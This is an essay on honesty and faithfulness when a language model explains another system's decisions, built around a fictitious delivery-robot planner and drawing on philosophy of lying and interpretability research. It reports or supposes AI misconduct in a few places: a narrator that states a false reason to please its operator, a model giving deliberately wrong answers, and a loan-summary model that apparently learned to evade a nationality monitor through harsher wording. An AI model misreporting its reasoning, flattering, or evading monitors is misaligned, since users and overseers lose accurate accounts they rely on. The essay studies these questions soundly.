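# Honesty and accuracy when a language model reports on another system's reasoning

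## A planner, a language model that speaks for it, and one worked example

In some AI systems, a planner chooses what the system does, and a separate language model, the narrator, explains to people what the planner did and why. Because the narrator did not make the decision, it can state exactly what it believes and still be wrong about the planner's reasoning. It is an open question when such a mistake counts as a failure of honesty and when it is only a lack of ability.

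Planners of this kind look ahead. Many of them use a world model, a learned predictor that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and returns the resulting state. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, reduce the idea to "state, action, next state". The planner also needs a way to choose between actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems that act in physical settings, describes the usual procedure, in which some mechanism proposes candidate behaviours, the model predicts the consequence of each, and a score ranks them. Engineers can write the score by hand, for instance as a sum of penalties, or the system can learn it from data. The planner then carries out the candidate with the best score.

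The planner doesn't explain its choices in words, and the people affected by them rarely want to read search trees, so developers add a language model as a narrator. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, built one for scientists who plan the route of a lunar rover. A tree search picks the order of stops, and the language model then answers questions about the route. The model can consult the planner's outputs and source code and re-run the planner under new conditions, but it cannot overrule the planner. Its instructions forbid terms such as "value estimates" and "reward functions" and require the scientists' own terms, such as time budgets and ice quality. The model therefore has to translate, which can introduce errors. Other narrators do less. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot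 explanations via large language models* (2026), the language model receives a finished comparison of two plans, with instructions to shorten and simplify it without changing its meaning.

### The delivery robot

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a town. The robot and all its numbers are fictitious. Its planner compares two routes. For each route, it predicts the travel time, battery use and risk to pedestrians, converts all three into penalties on one scale, and adds them up. It then chooses the route with the lower total.

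| | Time | Battery | Pedestrian risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| Route B | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

The planner takes Route B. A resident asks why, and the narrator answers: "It took the longer road to keep away from pedestrians."

The facts in that answer are correct. Route B does take longer than Route A, 12 against 10, and carries less risk to pedestrians, 1 against 2. The planner also counts pedestrian risk among its costs. But the word "to" makes the answer false, because it presents lower pedestrian risk as the reason for choosing Route B. Removing each cost in turn and adding up the rest shows this. Route B still wins without the pedestrian cost, 15 against 19, and without the time cost, 4 against 11. Only removing the battery cost changes the decision, and Route A then wins, 12 against 13.

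*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives a more formal way to reach the same result. They point out that when a car in a racing game swerves, a single total does not show whether it swerved towards the goal or away from an obstacle. They therefore split the total into meaningful types and, for each type *c*, take the difference Δ*c* between the chosen action and its rival. The disadvantage *d* is the combined size of all the differences that favour the rival. The positive half of what they call a minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds *d*. For the robot, Route B has an advantage of 6 on battery and 1 on pedestrians, and a disadvantage of 2 on time, so *d* = 2. Battery alone exceeds this, so the set does not need pedestrian risk, whose advantage of 1 would not be enough by itself. *A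 Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later systems that build on this method.

The narrator's answer is false, not just incomplete. It said that having fewer pedestrians made the longer road worth taking, but the pedestrian saving of 1 does not offset the delay of 2. The pedestrian term did widen the margin from 4 to 5, so an answer such as "mainly to save battery, and there are slightly fewer pedestrians too" would be fine. A resident who has heard that the robot goes out of its way to avoid people would also be misled about what it would do if Route B became busier. The pedestrian cost of Route B could rise from 1 to 5, more than double that of Route A, and the planner would still choose Route B, with a total cost of 20 against 21.

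### What the narrator can observe

Whether the narrator could have given a more accurate report depends on its access, meaning what it can observe of the planner. Access may include only the planner's behaviour, or also its logs and scores, or even its internal activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output.

Suppose the narrator knows only that the robot took Route B and that, according to a map, Route B is slower and quieter. A planner that gave weight only to pedestrians would have made the same choice, and so would one that gave weight only to its battery. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, faces a general form of this problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that infinitely many reward functions may fit any observed behaviour in a fixed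 environment. Some are trivial, such as a constant reward, under which every action is equally good. But two substantial and quite different reward functions can also both make the observed behaviour optimal.

More observation helps, up to a point. If both routes drained the battery equally, at a cost of 3 each, the planner would take Route A, at a total cost of 15 against 16, and an onlooker who saw that could rule out the planner that cares only about pedestrians. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, because no method that learns from a policy can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same policy. Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all the robot's costs changes neither its choices nor its reasons, and any reward function with the same best policies will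 do for someone who only wants a planner that acts equally well. An explanation, however, must also give the planner's actual reasons. In a town where every quiet road was also easy on the battery, a planner that cared about pedestrians and one that cared about the battery might drive identical routes for years, and a narrator that saw only their behaviour would have no grounds for preferring either explanation.

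Logs and scores can show whether the narrator's account is accurate, depending on what the log keeps. If it holds only the totals, 21 and 16, the narrator can say that Route B won and by how much, but it needs the columns to say why. Even a log with columns is limited, most obviously because it records what the planner predicted, which may not happen. In a small grid world, an agent trained by Juozapaitis and colleagues stopped right below a treasure and kept pushing against a wall. The split scores showed that it did this because its learned estimates predicted extra gold for any move that did not end the game. A narrator that reported "it expected more gold" would have described the agent's reasoning accurately, even though the agent's expectation was wrong.

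A score also covers only the candidates that the search put forward. If the robot's planner never considered a Route C, the table would not explain why. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested how much the score contributes to successful robot behaviour, and found that choosing by score often missed a successful sequence of actions that the search had already found. Planning still succeeded in the tasks where the agent could carry out part of a plan, look at the result and plan again. So the search or the replanning may be the real reason a robot ended up where it did. In the lunar rover, for example, the tree search fixes the order of the stops, and a later stage inserts detours to use up spare time, so a narrator that explained a detour by the values in the search tree would be citing the wrong stage.

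The planners in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* score each candidate by how close the learned representation of its predicted outcome is to that of an image of the goal. The log of such a planner has no columns for battery or pedestrians. If either influenced the choice, it did so inside the network, and you could find that out only by examining the activations.

Observing a network's activations is not quite enough to establish why it made a choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which one can judge from observed traces, from mechanistic faithfulness, which one can test only by intervening on the computation. An explanation is mechanistically faithful only if the factor it names is part of the causal chain that leads to the action. Suppose the robot's planner were an opaque network of this kind,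 with the same preferences as before, and researchers found a pattern in it that rises and falls with the number of pedestrians. This would show that the network represents pedestrians. To learn whether pedestrians were the reason for Route B, the researchers would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the choice changed, which it would not. Activations thus contain information that a log may lack, but extracting it requires experiments that a narrator has not done if it merely receives the numbers.

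### Faithful and plausible explanations

The narrator's answer about pedestrians is a good example of an explanation that sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard pair of terms. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its decision. One of their cases closely resembles the narrator. It is an extra component, trained on example explanations, that writes a textual explanation of a model's decision. They note that such training favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

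Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell the two apart by reading carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing whether users do better with the explanation than without it doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model decided. The robot avoids this problem only because its planner computes a sum that anyone can redo.

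*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be objectively correct as an argument for a conclusion and still be unfaithful, if the model reached the conclusion by different reasoning. Lower pedestrian risk is a good argument for Route B, and a town councillor could use it to defend the robot's choice, but the narrator presented it as the cause of that choice. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, defines faithfulness as the match between the features that drive a decision and the features that the explanation emphasises. By that definition, the narrator's explanation was unfaithful because it emphasised pedestrians when battery drove the decision.

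Ho and colleagues use "faithful" differently. They measure the share of their rover assistant's factual claims that the simulation data and tool outputs support. This is a sensible way to check for invented claims, but the robot's narrator could still score well, because the data support both the longer travel time and the lower pedestrian risk. A checker would find the mistake only by treating the reason itself as a separate claim.

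*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The resident who believes the pedestrian story will predict that the robot takes Route A when the streets are empty and Route B when the battery costs are equal. The robot actually takes Route B in the first case and Route A in the second, as someone who had been told "to save battery" would predict. But the test assumes that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg find beneath much work on the subject. If all the roads that save battery ran along the river, "it prefers the river" would predict the robot's trips very well, even though the planner has no term for rivers. Because an unfaithful explanation can pass the test in this way, a pass is weaker evidence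 than a failure.

### Belief and truth

Whether the narrator believes its report is a separate question from whether the report matches the planner. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether language models lie under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare a model's belief with the truth to measure accuracy, and its statement with its belief to measure honesty. They complain that developers often mistake tests of knowledge for tests of honesty, so that a better-informed model looks more honest. Similarly, giving the narrator the cost table will probably improve its reports, but the improvement may come only from better access.

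Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, which the robot can illustrate.

| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The narrator believes it** | It reads the cost table, concludes that battery decided the matter, and says so. | It sees a quiet street on the map, concludes that pedestrians decided the matter, and says so. |
| **The narrator does not believe it** | It concludes that pedestrians decided the matter, says "battery" because the operator likes to hear about savings, and happens to be right. | It reads the cost table, concludes that battery decided the matter, and says "pedestrians" because that sounds more considerate. |

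The lower row would also have to include a narrator with no view on the matter, and it is debatable whether a language model has beliefs about a planner at all. But the table is enough to show the difficulty. In both right-hand cells, the resident gets the same sentence and forms the same mistaken expectations. The upper right cell also covers very different narrators: one that had only the map and made its best guess, one that could have opened the cost table but did not, and one that came to believe the planner had considerate motives because its training rewarded it for reporting them. Which of these false reports are failures of honesty?

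## Lying, sincerity and truthfulness: why a sincere but mistaken narrator does not lie

The most serious charge against a narrator that gives a false reason is that it lied. Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, but *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out a traditional one. To lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true. A liar has to meet all four conditions in this definition.

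### The four conditions

Lying requires a statement, made in words or in other conventional signs such as a nod. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may deceive people but does not lie to them, and neither does someone who keeps quiet. If the narrator never mentions the battery, its silence is not a lie, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

A liar also has to believe that the statement is false. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes it, he is not lying, even if there are no weapons. This condition also means that some speakers who intend to deceive are not lying, because they believe what they say. In one well-known case, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, and leaves out that she had a date with him last night. Philosophers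 call this a palter. A narrator that had read the cost table, knew that battery had decided the choice of route, and answered "Route B carries less risk to pedestrians" would also be paltering, because it would believe its answer but leave the resident with the wrong reason for the choice.

Under the traditional definition, a lie must be addressed to another person who the speaker believes can understand it. You can't lie to an eavesdropper, even if you are speaking in order to fool him. The resident who asked about the route is clearly an addressee, but an operator who reads the transcript a week later may not be.

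The final condition for lying, that the speaker intends the other person to believe the statement, is disputed. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, and many philosophers now think the speaker need not even intend to be believed. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated but tells a dean that he did not. The student knows that the dean punishes only those who confess, and he does not care whether the dean believes him. Carson thinks he is lying anyway, because he "warrants" the statement, meaning that he implicitly guarantees its truth. One reply is that nobody can guarantee a statement to a hearer who already knows it is false, so if the dean knows the student cheated, the student is not lying by Carson's own definition. *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili's survey of the debate, reports growing agreement that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Marsili thinks it requires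 a genuine assertion, by which the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what they say.

This dispute makes little difference to a narrator that believes its own report, because both sides keep the second condition. But belief comes in degrees, which complicates that condition. A politician may be certain that his claim is false, think it probably false, or have no idea whether it is true. Carson considers two looser versions of the condition, one requiring only that the speaker not believe the statement, and the other requiring that the speaker think it at least probably false. Marsili objects that the first may include cases of plain uncertainty, and that the second sets the boundary at a fairly arbitrary point. He proposes instead that speakers are insincere when they are more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

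Under Marsili's criterion, a narrator can be insincere even when it gives its best guess, because there are usually more than two candidate explanations and the most likely one may still be probably false. Suppose that the narrator has seen only the map, and gives a 45 per cent chance that pedestrians decided the matter, 35 per cent that battery did, and 20 per cent that something else did. Pedestrians are its best guess, but it thinks that guess is more likely false than true, so a flat "to keep away from pedestrians" would be slightly insincere. Adding "probably" would not help, though "my best guess is" would. To give the pedestrian explanation sincerely without that qualification, the narrator has to think it more likely than not. The rest of the argument assumes that it does.

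### Deceiving

Unlike lying, deceiving doesn't require a statement, but it does require success. The usual definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Mary's palter deceives John if he falls for it.

Carson again proposes a weaker condition, that the deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. In an example that supports him, a man with no opinion about the condition of a bridge convinces a woman that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. A narrator with no view about the planner would be in the man's position if it set out to convince the resident of the pedestrian story, but a narrator that believes the story is not, because it is trying to give the resident what it takes to be the truth.

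Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold that people can also deceive by mistake. On their broadest definition, causing a false belief is enough. If someone wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells a colleague, who believes her, she has deceived him. By that standard, the mistaken narrator deceives the resident too. Many other philosophers use "deceive" only when the act is intentional and "mislead" whether it is intentional or not. That usage seems better here, because people who hear that a system deceived them will usually take this to mean that it was trying to.

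### Accuracy and Sincerity

These definitions cover what speakers do with their beliefs, not how they formed them. The philosopher Bernard Williams treated both questions together in his book *Truth and Truthfulness*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Williams writes about two virtues of truthfulness, Accuracy and Sincerity, and offers no theory of truth. The New York Review of Books describes Accuracy as the disposition to take care, within reasonable limits, to have the best evidence possible and to weigh it impartially. Sincerity means sharing what one believes, according to Levine's *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*. Levine adds that each virtue is of little use without the other, since sincerity is not much good if one's beliefs are childish fantasies.

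Williams's Accuracy is a habit of inquiry, which is different from being right. A narrator can study a map carefully and still be wrong, or guess carelessly and correctly name the battery. The two narrators that sincerely say "pedestrians" are both wrong, but one had only the map, while the other showed a lack of Accuracy because it never opened the cost table.

Accuracy may require more than trying to form correct beliefs. *Truthfulness* (2020), a dissertation on Williams, gives a stronger account, on which Accuracy involves characteristically ensuring that one's beliefs are correct. A narrator with only a map could not ensure this for its beliefs about the planner's reasons, however careful it was. On the stronger account, it would lack the virtue through no fault of its own, and the remedy would be to give it the cost table or to stop asking it for the planner's reasons.

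People who call a speaker honest may mean that the speaker is sincere or that what the speaker says is accurate. Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *When liars are considered honest*, distinguish belief-speaking, which aims to express sincerely what one believes, from fact-speaking, which aims to communicate the actual state of the world. They use the distinction to explain why 75 per cent of Republicans in an April 2018 poll considered Donald Trump honest while fact-checkers were recording thousands of false or misleading claims. They suggest that his supporters were judging whether he meant what he said.

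They also describe an analysis of four million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. The researchers scored each tweet by how closely its language resembled words typical of belief-speaking, such as "feel" and "guess", or of fact-speaking, such as "evidence" and "evaluate". In both parties, tweets with more fact-speaking linked to more trustworthy news sources. Among Republicans, a 10 per cent increase in belief-speaking was associated with a 12.8-point drop in source quality on a 100-point scale. There was no such association among Democrats.

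A resident who asks why the robot took Route B wants fact-speaking. The narrator's opinion of the planner matters to the resident only as evidence about the planner, so a sincere mistake fails to give the resident what they asked for, even though it isn't a lie. The tweet scores can't easily detect such failures because they measure vocabulary. A narrator trained on engineering reports could write "the evidence indicates" before a pure guess and score as a fact-speaker.

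### Honest, undeluded and truthful

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet in what they say, put the relations between belief, statement and world into logical form. For every statement *S*:

- Truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: if the system states *S*, then the system believes *S*.

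A system that is honest and undeluded is also truthful. Suppose such a system states *S*. Because it is honest, it believes *S*, and because it is undeluded, *S* is true. So everything it states is true, which is what "truthful" means. The proof doesn't require the system to be completely free from delusion, only that the beliefs it states be true. A narrator with false beliefs about the weather can still report truthfully on the planner, as long as it doesn't state them.

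The proof fails without the second property. If the narrator falsely believes that the planner chose Route B to keep away from pedestrians, it can say so and be perfectly honest, but it is not truthful. An honest narrator makes false statements about the planner only when it has false beliefs about the planner, and training the narrator to be more honest will not correct those beliefs.

Truthfulness doesn't strictly imply honesty either, since a system could state only truths and believe none of them. That would take extraordinary luck, so Evans and colleagues say a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. They also note that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements trivially satisfies all three definitions. A narrator that answered every question about the planner with "I can't say" would come close to that, but it would be useless.

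In practice, Evans and colleagues treat truthfulness as a matter of degree, because anyone who says a lot will sometimes be wrong, though they think complete honesty may be achievable. They still prefer truthfulness as a standard because an evaluator can test it by comparing statements with the world, while testing honesty requires knowing what the system believes. In the robot example, checking a statement against the cost table takes a minute.

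### The argument for acquittal

The case for the mistaken narrator can now be put in four lines.

1. A speaker lies only if it does not believe what it says.
2. The narrator believes that the planner chose Route B to keep away from pedestrians.
3. That is what the narrator says.
4. So the narrator does not lie.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is deliberately weak. The traditional definition of lying requires that the speaker believe the statement is false, while Carson's loosest version requires only that the speaker not believe it is true. A narrator meets neither requirement if it believes its report.

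The robot's narrator, misled by the map, tells the resident something false, but it believes the statement and intends the resident to believe it too. In *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, Pepp writes that a speaker who says something false in error is incorrect but not untruthful. For Pepp, untruthfulness is a conflict between thought and speech, and this narrator says what it thinks.

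Some writers reject the first premise. A few count any statement made with an intention to deceive as a lie, even if the speaker believes it. This would make Mary a liar but not the narrator, which has no such intention. Definitions that ignore the speaker's mind are a bigger problem for the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes one that defines lying as any behaviour whose function is to provide others with false information, and Evans and colleagues use "lie" for false statements that some process has selected for the speaker's benefit. A narrator could believe every word and still lie in either sense. Marsili objects that treating lying and deception as the same thing loses a useful distinction and departs from how people ordinarily talk. That is a fair objection to using the word "lie" this way, but it doesn't show that selected falsehoods are harmless.

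The second premise can also be hard to assess. Pepp discusses a British professor who has concluded from the evidence that foreign degrees are as good as British ones, although her hiring decisions show that "deep down" she believes British ones are superior. To protect university funding, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. Pepp thinks the professor is clearly being untruthful, even though it is unclear what she believes. A narrator could be similarly divided if it attributed the robot's trips to pedestrians but, when asked where the robot would go next, made predictions that made sense only if the trips depended on the battery.

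Another of Pepp's cases bears on access. One morning, Sue notices a man on the bus with a bag of beach gear and thinks he is skipping work. The man is her colleague Tom, but she doesn't recognise him from behind. Later, just after seeing Tom in his office, she tells her boss that he has skipped work to go to the beach. Sue is lying, even though in a sense she believes of Tom exactly what she says about him.

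The same kind of confusion can clear the narrator of lying. Suppose the planner's log labels the three costs only as c1, c2 and c3. The narrator correctly works out that c2 decided the matter, but wrongly infers from the map that c2 stands for pedestrians. In fact c2 is the battery cost, so in a sense the narrator believes that the battery cost was decisive. But it doesn't know that c2 is the battery cost, so its answer, "pedestrians", is sincere. An investigator who finds the right answer in the narrator's inputs or working has therefore not yet shown that it lied. The investigator would have to show that the narrator had connected that answer with the resident's question.

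### The lie that happens to be true

In the reverse case, the narrator gives a true answer that it does not believe. It believes pedestrians were the reason for the decision but says "battery" to please its operator.

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins and, to mislead the guards, tells them that he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Under the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although his statement was true and did not deceive the guards about where Gris was.

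The verdict on the narrator is the same, provided it wants the operator to believe the answer. It presumably does, since news of savings is unlikely to please an operator who doesn't believe it. Williams defined lying as saying what you believe false while intending the hearer to think that you believe it, and the flattering narrator meets that definition too. Some definitions also require the statement to be false. The *Oxford English Dictionary* includes this condition, as do both of Carson's definitions, though Carson is prepared to drop it.

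| | Believes "pedestrians", says "pedestrians" | Believes "pedestrians", says "battery" |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition | Not a lie | A lie |
| Williams | Not a lie | A lie |
| Carson, with the falsity condition | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| *Oxford English Dictionary* | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Usual definition of deceiving | Does not deceive | Does not deceive about the planner |
| Honest, in the sense of Evans and colleagues | Yes | No |
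| The statement is true | No | Yes |

The definitions disagree only about the flattering narrator. This narrator deceives the operator about one thing, its own opinion. That could matter a good deal the next time the operator relies on the narrator, because the flattering answer may then be false.

Experiments have tested whether ordinary speakers think a lie must be false. Turri and Turri (2015), in *The Truth about Lying*, gave 170 people in the United States a story about Jacob, who thinks his friend Mary is at her brother's house when she is at the grocery store. Federal agents come looking for her. In one version, Jacob honestly tells them she is at her brother's, which is false, and only 8 per cent said he lied or did not tell the truth. In the other, he tries to mislead them by saying she is at the grocery store, which is true, and 78 per cent said the same.

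Turri and Turri suspected that people were answering from Jacob's point of view, or using the word "lied" to express disapproval. They ran a second experiment whose four possible answers separated what Jacob tried to do from what he managed to do. Of those who read the version in which Jacob's dishonest statement was true, 88 per cent chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and only 2 out of 41 classed it as a successful lie. In a third experiment, 90 per cent said that Jacob "actually did lie" when his dishonest statement was false, and 10 per cent said so when it was true. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

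Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *Lying despite telling the truth*, replied that these answers are consistent with the standard view given how people interpret questions in conversation, and reported three experiments that support it. The reply is plausible. If a lie only requires disbelief, it is close to impossible to try to lie and fail once you have spoken, so people who hold that view need another meaning for "failed to tell a lie", most obviously that Jacob failed to fool the agents. Marsili also reads the evidence as showing that laypeople classify insincere but true assertions as lies.

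Both sides of this disagreement accept that the mistaken narrator does not lie. In the second experiment by Turri and Turri, 88 per cent of those who read about an honest but false statement said that the speaker, Jacob, had tried to tell the truth but failed, which also describes the narrator. But not everyone judges this way. *If someone is wrong but sincere, is it a lie?*, a study of 194 children, found that those aged five and six were more likely than those aged nine and ten to call objectively false statements lies. Adha, in a doctoral dissertation, found that Hungarian and Russian participants gave most weight to whether the speaker believed the statement was false, while Indonesian and Chinese participants gave most weight to whether it was actually false. Some people who discover the narrator's mistake may therefore say that it lied to them, meaning only that what it told them was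 untrue.

### What the argument leaves open

The second premise assumes that the narrator has a belief about the planner. If a language model can produce the sentence about pedestrians without such a belief, the premise is false and the argument fails. The narrator would still not be lying under the traditional definition, because it would not believe the sentence false. But it might be lying under Carson's loosest definition, which requires only that the speaker warrant a false statement without believing it. A narrator that mistakenly believed the sentence would not be lying under either definition.

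Even if a narrator has beliefs and reports them sincerely, this shows only that it is not lying, and honesty may require more than sincerity. Williams considered care in forming beliefs as important as candour in expressing them, and a narrator that never opened the cost table took little care.

The narrator may also be the wrong speaker to examine. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who believes what she tells the public, although other staff know it is false. They observe that we might say the company lied even if she did not. Similarly, the delivery robot's planner had computed the battery use before the narrator said anything about pedestrians.

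## Whether a language model has beliefs about the planner and makes assertions about it

The defence of the mistaken narrator is that it says what it believes, so it isn't lying. This assumes that the narrator has beliefs about the planner, and that it asserts something when it produces a sentence about the planner. If either assumption fails, the narrator is neither sincere nor insincere.

### Whether the narrator asserts anything

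*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of being true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, but one trained further for correctness may meet it. So a narrator trained to report the planner's reasons correctly might qualify, while one trained only to keep residents happy might not, even if both produced the same sentence about pedestrians.

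According to *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for being open to sanction. Other agents must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. The narrator could meet the first two, since residents can learn to distrust it and developers can retrain it on residents' complaints. The third is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record, but a bad record does it no harm, so it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature. For a loss of credibility to harm a system, they think, the system would probably have to be conscious or care about something, and they see little reason to think that either is true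 of current chatbots. On this account, the narrator is like the thermometer and asserts nothing unless its operator is asserting something through it.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He uses "assertion" to mean speech that passes on knowledge by giving one's word. Making an assertion requires the ability to cooperate with the hearer, and cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. When people work together and one has this respect for the other, the other owes it in return. You owe a person an apology if you walk away while they are in mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers from this that language models lack discursive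 respect for their users.

This last step is open to doubt, because a narrator could be reliably disposed to work out what the resident wants to know, and to answer only that question, without being something that anyone can slight. Almotahari would reply that such a disposition isn't respect in the relevant sense, because anyone who really respects others has a claim to be respected in return. But then whether the narrator asserts anything depends on whether people can wrong it, and hardly at all on how it treats the resident's question. He does accept that language models can pass on knowledge in other ways, perhaps as a reliable clock or an animal's signal does. If he is right, the resident should treat the narrator as an instrument and believe it because of its track record, not because it has given its word.

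Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They note that chatbots do much of what asserters do, such as defending their claims, giving reasons for them, and usually withdrawing them when someone shows that they are unsupported. But chatbots may only partly understand their words, and may have only something like beliefs and intentions. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, and others only in a faltering form. Williams and Bayne call what she does proto-assertion, and think that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths and weaknesses.

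This position fits the narrator best. If the narrator asserts nothing, then on any definition of lying that requires an assertion, neither a narrator that flatters its operator nor one that misreads a map is lying, and we have no way to describe the obvious difference between them. If the narrator's sentences are proto-assertions, we can ask whether they match its beliefs, although a mismatch might be something less than a full lie.

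### Two tests of belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system believes something insofar as treating it as a rational agent with that belief helps people predict what it will do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts this pragmatic test. Programmers ascribe beliefs in this way when they say that a model "thinks" their project uses a software tool it doesn't use, correct the model, and get better code. On this test, the narrator believes that pedestrians determined the planner's choice if ascribing that belief helps predict the narrator's other behaviour, such as which routes it expects the robot to take and which figures it looks up.

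A stricter test requires an internal state that represents the content of the belief. Smith and colleagues think that such a state may be enough for belief but isn't necessary. Their example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. Its opponent can learn to expect these attacks, even though the program may find each one through a new search and have no component that represents "discovered attack". A narrator could similarly favour considerate explanations without having any single state that represents pedestrians as the reason.

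There is some evidence that language models have suitable states. Williams and Bayne describe work by Marks and Tegmark, who examined two models from the Llama family and found directions in their internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the states affected what the models did. Researchers could run a similar experiment on the narrator by looking for a state that tracks whether it accepts "battery decided the matter", altering that state, and checking whether its explanations and its predictions about routes change together. The result might still not be a simple yes or no. Herrmann and Levinstein, who have urged caution about such findings, propose four criteria for belief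 that an internal state can meet to varying degrees.

A belief can also be indefinite. Smith and colleagues mention a person who says they left their keycard at home but may have no belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, the narrator may believe that pedestrians had something to do with the choice of Route B without having a view on whether they made the difference. That belief is true, since pedestrian risk counted slightly in favour of Route B. But "It took the longer road to keep away from pedestrians" means that pedestrians did make the difference, so a narrator with only the indefinite belief would be claiming more than it believes.

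### Why a model's beliefs are hard to establish

Smith and colleagues asked how to test a deception detector, a method for telling when a model is strategically trying to mislead someone. A fair test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Labeling them requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and Smith and colleagues argue that there are not yet enough examples where both are clear.

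A model's beliefs seem to depend heavily on context. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this identity and was hard to talk out of it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They suggest that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself, so that "I am Qwen" was false but honest. The same could happen if a developer told the narrator, "You speak for a robot that puts pedestrians first." A researcher might find that the narrator says "battery" without that line and "pedestrians" with it, but this would not show that it was lying in the second case, because the line might have changed what it believed.

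Role play causes a different problem. In one test scenario, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a breach at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described its own ramrod posture and steady voice. This looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive. In another test, a user asked Gemma, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single letter, and said that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. Someone trying to deceive would not normally add that explanation, so the wrong letter may have been a clumsy refusal. Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may instead have tried to deceive the user and failed to keep quiet about it.

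Inferring beliefs from behaviour is also hard without knowing what the system wants. Food and safety are usually good guesses for animals, but it is unclear which drives, if any, to assume for language models. A narrator that says "pedestrians" may believe it and want to inform the resident, or disbelieve it and want to please the operator.

People's actions often reveal that they don't believe what they say. A chatbot that only talks can't reveal its beliefs this way, and if it contradicts itself, researchers have no way to tell which statement it believes. A narrator with tools is easier to study because it can also act. Suppose it tells residents that the robot was avoiding pedestrians, but when an engineer asks it to make the planner choose Route A, it starts with the battery figures. This would be good evidence that it believes the battery determined the planner's choice.

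Some misleading behaviour may not involve a relevant belief. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that wrote summaries of loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in harsher terms. The summaries alone do not show whether it was planning to fool the monitor or had only acquired a habit of writing critically about some people.

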